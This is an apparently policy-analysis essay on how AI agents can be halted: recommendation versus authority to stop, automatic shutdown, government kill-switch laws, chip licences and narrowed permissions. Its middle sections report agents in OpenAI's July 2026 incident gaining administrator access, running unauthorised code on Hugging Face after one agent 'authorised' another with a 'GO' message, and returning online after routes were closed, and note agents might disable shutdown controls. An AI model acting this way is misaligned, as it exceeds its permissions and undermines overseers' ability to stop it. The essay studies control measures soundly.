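In California's refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge may order one. The same division could work for agents, because the person who notices a problem may not know what a halt would disrupt. At Lac-Mégantic, firefighters shut down an engine without knowing that it was holding the train's brakes on.

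The evidence is less encouraging about whether decision-makers comply with requests to halt. Claymore's manager heard three requests to stop production and kept pumping. Waymo declined the Austin school district's request. A request may raise the decision-maker's estimate of the danger, but it doesn't change what the decision-maker stands to lose. In the earlier example, a supplier's warning that raised the company's estimated chance of harm from 10% to 40% would still leave it below the company's 50% threshold.

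Perez would strengthen requests under the EU's AI Act. When a high-risk system causes a serious incident, the deployer must currently inform the provider before the public authority. He would have deployers inform both at once and would give deployers access to the provider's records of its tests on the system. If a deployer presented credible evidence, the authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. These changes would help a hospital or bank whose model was going wrong, but wouldn't give the umbrella maker the same power, because it is not a deployer.

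He contrasts such deployers with airlines, which don't build aircraft but can challenge the manufacturer because they have their own engineers and flight data. Businesses that deploy AI usually can't inspect the model, so they see its failures without knowing the cause, and a provider can easily dismiss their evidence.

Employees who ask for a halt need protection too. California and Connecticut now forbid developers of the most capable models from retaliating against safety staff who report certain catastrophic risks. Large developers must also keep an anonymous internal channel for these reports and update the person who used it. But these laws don't protect people who halt a system, and they don't cover the retailer's clerk.

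If an unanswered warning put the disputed orders on hold, as suggested earlier, warnings would be harder to ignore. The retailer would have to check that each warning came from a real supplier, because a fake one could hold up orders if nobody answered it. It would also need a named buyer on duty. In the experiments with teams of AI agents, naming a safety lead worked better than telling every agent it was responsible, though software agents are only a rough guide to how a purchasing office would behave.

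### Let the developer's systems halt agents automatically

With automatic shutdown, nobody needs the courage to stop the system at the right moment. Knight Capital's staff didn't read 97 warning emails, and airline pilots continue about 97% of unstable approaches. At OpenAI, on-call staff decided in June 2026 that a suspicious test could continue, and in July more than five hours passed between an alert and the first halts.

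OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes autonomous shutdown for severe problems as the company's long-term aim. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a planned intermediate step, software that would end a test if the staff it alerted did not respond within a short time. The company is also building a tool that could halt every test of a certain type or every test using a certain kind of agent, so that staff would not have to find each run separately when a problem has spread.

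OpenAI ran one of its automatic reviewers on records of the July incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. But the reviewer wasn't running on those tests at the time, and neither were the monitors that read models' reasoning, although OpenAI already used those monitors on much of its training and on most of its staff's coding agents. A company can therefore have a good monitor and still not use it where it is most needed. The extra computing may be one reason. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work.

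An automatic system also makes mistakes that a person with more context might avoid. Commercial models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack because their safeguards misclassified the victim as an attacker. An automatic system would probably let the umbrella orders through, since each one looks like ordinary business to the developer.

The agents also must not be able to access the shutdown control. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, so they might have been able to disable a control that ran there. The technical report recommends several independent safeguards for this reason, and assumes that agents may attack them.

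OpenAI is also training its models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible. This could make many halts unnecessary, but the July incident shows why it can't replace them. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on their message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued.

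Automatic shutdown is easiest to justify in a developer's own tests, where ending a run leaves little unfinished work and the developer bears the consequences of a false alarm. When the agent belongs to a customer, the developer doesn't know which lorries the agent has booked or which payments are half complete. Supporters of automation could answer that the system should pause one risky action and alert the customer, and shut the whole agent down only in severe cases. Someone still has to set the threshold for "severe", and outsiders currently have little way to check it. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that the company did not give Congress the logs from the July breach.

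### Let a government agency order a halt

A public agency loses no sales when it stops a model, so it can in principle weigh everyone's losses. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) compares the halt orders in his AI Kill Switch Act with existing powers to remove contaminated food or hazardous toys from sale. He argues that the government's improvised use of export controls in June 2026 shows why it needs a procedure in place before an emergency.

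Mine inspectors and aviation authorities show that halts ordered by public officials can work. California's suspension of Cruise also stopped a company that might otherwise have kept operating. But officials have reason to hesitate, because the public will blame them for a needless shutdown. They also usually learn of a danger late, and from the company that caused it. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* argues that a shutdown power works only if someone can tell in real time that a model has crossed a threshold.

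Perez would address this by giving independent evaluators an enforceable right to inspect models and the tests behind a developer's safety claims. Evaluators could contest the developer's findings, and the supervising authority would have to respond to their objections. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies and publish what they find. These promises are voluntary, so a developer could withdraw access when an evaluator's findings mattered most.

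#### Unclear powers and political misuse

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier write in Lawfare that kill-switch proposals are "dangerously unclear." The hardest part of their complaint to answer is when a halt is justified. An agency that waits for proof may act too late, but acting on suspicion can do a lot of damage if the suspicion is wrong.

The June order shows the problem with an unclear standard. According to Perez, the government cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's conclusion that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent framework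 for using it.

The restart was more orderly. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the bypass, the government checked it, and access returned in stages. No law required any of this, so another government could keep a model offline without saying what the developer must fix.

That leaves room for political misuse. A government could halt a model because its developer had criticised an official, or threaten a halt to obtain a favour. Rejecting the AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't remove this risk, because the government has already stopped two models without it. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, from the English industry group NEPIC, notes that American technology companies want a transparent law free of the political pressures seen in export controls. A requirement to give reasons, quick court review and an automatic expiry date would each make misuse harder. The bill has a form of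 court review but no expiry date.

Secrecy would make misuse hard to detect. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require the withdrawal of a general-purpose model. According to The Next Web, nobody outside the Commission knows whether it has used this power, because the AI Office publishes nothing about it.

#### Harm to people who rely on the model

Stopping a widely used model can also hurt people. Suppose a halt in the earlier example would also cost outsiders $500,000, because hospitals and shops rely on the same model. The total cost of halting becomes $550,000, and the threshold based on everyone's losses rises from 4.5% back to 50%. An agency that considered only the harm from the faulty agent would stop it far too readily.

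The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that attackers could use a required shutdown mechanism to switch off agents that banks, power grids and water systems will depend on. It compares the bill with the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption device that gave officials a way to read messages. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip within a year.

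The comparison is weaker for models that run on the developer's own servers, since the developer can already cut off any customer. The bill would mainly let the government order a cutoff and require the developer to maintain the ability to carry it out. An attacker who forged such an order could still do great damage, which is a good reason to make orders hard to fake. CyberScoop also warns that foreign governments may avoid American agents that Washington can order shut down. The June order gives them some reason to worry even without the bill.

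To prepare for the harm from lost services, Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities have a duty to keep a minimum service running without AI, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. He finds no such duty in existing law. In the example above, a backup that cut the outsiders' cost of a halt from $500,000 to $50,000 would lower the threshold from 50% to about 9%, so a good backup plan also makes an early halt easier to justify. The agency would need its own plan so that it doesn't depend on the system it is trying to stop.

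#### Britain's objection

Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported in September that the British government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch. One objection, given in the article's headline, is that superintelligent systems built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. This seriously limits what one country can do about a hostile or uncontrolled system abroad, but it matters less for agents that British companies run on British servers, which the government could reach.

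A British MP has proposed a narrower power, according to NEPIC. The government could order the shutdown of an AI system, or of a data centre running one, if it had reasonable grounds to believe the technology was compromised and likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale or harm human life. The proposal would suit an attack on a hospital's agent, but it might not cover an agent that had misunderstood its instructions, because nobody would have compromised it.

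### Make every party able to stop its own part

No single party can reach every place where someone can halt an agent. Perez's main proposal would therefore require each party that controls one of those places to maintain a working way to stop the agent and to use it when ordered. Before the agent went into use, a common interruption plan would bind everyone whose help might be needed. The retailer's plan would cover its IT department, the developer and the cloud firm, so that none of them could restart what another had stopped.

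He would also let the agency that oversees a system send emergency orders to infrastructure providers, such as cloud firms and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. The agency could issue an order only when necessary to prevent serious, imminent harm. The order would identify the activity to stop, limit the disruption to other users, give reasons, and state the conditions for restarting and who must confirm they are met. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was needed. People affected by the order could ask for a prompt review.

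These terms are clearer than the AI Kill Switch Act, especially about the restart. EU financial market rules offer some support for overlapping powers, since they require both trading firms and exchanges to be able to cancel orders. The platforms neighbouring Piper Alpha kept pumping oil partly because the platforms had no common procedure for shutting down when one of them could not communicate.

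Voluntary cooperation has a poor record by comparison. Perez describes the effort to contain Conficker, a computer worm that spread from November 2008. The effort required help from antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers, and one participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". EU law requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have written agreements with the suppliers of its components, but these cover compliance with the AI Act and needn't specify who does what in an emergency. Lawmakers could extend them to do so. Under its internal standard, Microsoft already asks its developers to describe how to turn features off and how long that takes to reach every user.

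Perez's own count gives less support to the duty to maintain a stop, because in most incidents where an agent was not stopped, a stop already existed but nobody used it. A business like the retailer would probably benefit less from a new switch than from a clear rule about who must press the existing one.

The emergency orders could make up for some of this hesitation, but only in serious cases, unlike the one involving umbrellas. Perez also leaves it to "the agency charged with oversight of the system" to act, but many AI agents have no such overseer. A single authority would need contacts at every provider and a way to confirm each halt, while several authorities would have to coordinate before acting. If the cloud firm's servers were abroad, the agency might have no power over them.

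A small company would struggle to arrange the plan by itself, because a cloud firm is unlikely to negotiate separately with each customer. A law could require large suppliers to offer a standard plan, with a contact who answers at night and a test at least once a year. The suppliers would bear part of the cost and probably pass it on to customers.

Perez expects some of these arrangements to fail, so he adds the backup services and manual controls described above. He would also limit the irreversible actions an agent can take before anyone has time to stop it.

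### Stop the agent unless someone renews its permission

An agent usually runs until someone stops it. Under a renewal rule, it stops when its permission expires unless someone extends it. A clerk's hesitation would no longer keep the agent running, because doing nothing would halt it. Perez sees this as a partial answer to laws that leave a company to judge when its own system has become dangerous, although the result depends on who renews the permission and on what evidence.

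The retailer could do this with the key that lets its agent place orders. If the key lasted twelve hours, an agent that orders every hour could place up to twelve bad orders before it stopped. A one-hour key would limit the damage to one order, but staff would have to renew it 24 times a day and would soon do so without looking. The water crews ticked checklist items they couldn't satisfy, which suggests that a frequent check quickly becomes a formality. Renewing the key at the start of each night shift, after a buyer has looked at the day's orders, might be a reasonable compromise.

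Several proposals would build the same idea into the processors that run AI models. The Center for a New American Security's "operating licence" would link a chip to a licence key that someone must periodically renew. In a version described on Slashdot, a regulator would renew the licence, the chip maker would administer it, and a chip with an expired licence would stop or slow down. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that each chip in a data centre could require a message from the authorities every minute.

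A message that arrives every minute has to be automatic, so an official would still have to decide to cut it off. Nitzberg's version would guard against a severed connection, but not against an official who hesitates. A licence that a person renews once a month would require a decision each time, but a faulty agent could do damage for up to a month before the licence expired. Chip licences are therefore a poor way to stop a particular agent that is already misbehaving.

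Their advantage is that they could stop even a downloaded model, although older chips would keep working without a licence. This reach matters most for a worldwide halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) recommends that countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI worldwide, whether or not they now agree that a stop is necessary. Vermeer thinks it would be almost impossible to cut off a system globally, whereas doing so locally may only mean unplugging a cable.

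Chip licences also have the most serious side effects of the six proposals. A chip may run both a hospital's model and a faulty agent, so letting its licence lapse would stop both. An attack on the renewal system, or an ordinary network failure, could shut down thousands of unrelated services. Whoever controlled renewals would also have great political power. Requiring several independent bodies to agree before a licence lapses would be a safeguard, but it would slow down an urgent halt. Another option would be to make a chip run slowly for a time after its licence expires, so that hospitals could switch to a backup before it stops.

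### Narrow what the agent may do

Most of these proposals become easier to accept when a partial halt is possible. Suppose the company in the first example could block only the suspicious orders, at a cost of $4,000 instead of $50,000. If this prevented the same harm, the company would act once the chance of harm passed 4%. That is slightly below the 4.5% threshold for a full halt when everyone's losses are counted, and it requires no new liability. The clerk would also have much less to explain afterward.

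Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School describes a kill switch as a set of actions that can "stop, isolate, and safely degrade" a system. He adds in Hall's article that companies must decide beforehand how to use these actions. The retailer would need to set up separate permissions for umbrellas and milk before the fault, because they would be hard to create on a Friday night.

Some restrictions can work before anyone notices a problem. Perez proposes a delay between an agent's instruction and any irreversible effect. A bank would hold a transfer before completing it, and a database would keep deleted records recoverable for a while. He would delay only actions that could do enough harm to justify the wait, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous. He would also keep copies of essential records where the agent can't reach them. Replit's customer recovered his database because an earlier version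 survived.

Narrowing an agent's permissions works well when the fault is ordinary and the staff understand it, but it is risky when they don't know what the agent is doing. In early July 2026, OpenAI closed the route its agents had used to take control of its software store, but within days the agents were back on the internet. Knight Capital's attempted repair increased its losses because trading continued during it. In such cases it is safer to stop everything first and then restore permissions one at a time.

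Lieu describes the opposite order for his bill: "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do." That makes sense for a model that hospitals depend on, if a limited restriction will reliably contain the problem. But an official who tries three restrictions on an agent that keeps evading them may act too late for a full halt to work. A law could let the official skip the milder steps once an agent has evaded a control. The retailer could adopt the same rule, with the clerk first blocking umbrella orders and then shutting the agent down if it emails the supplier instead.
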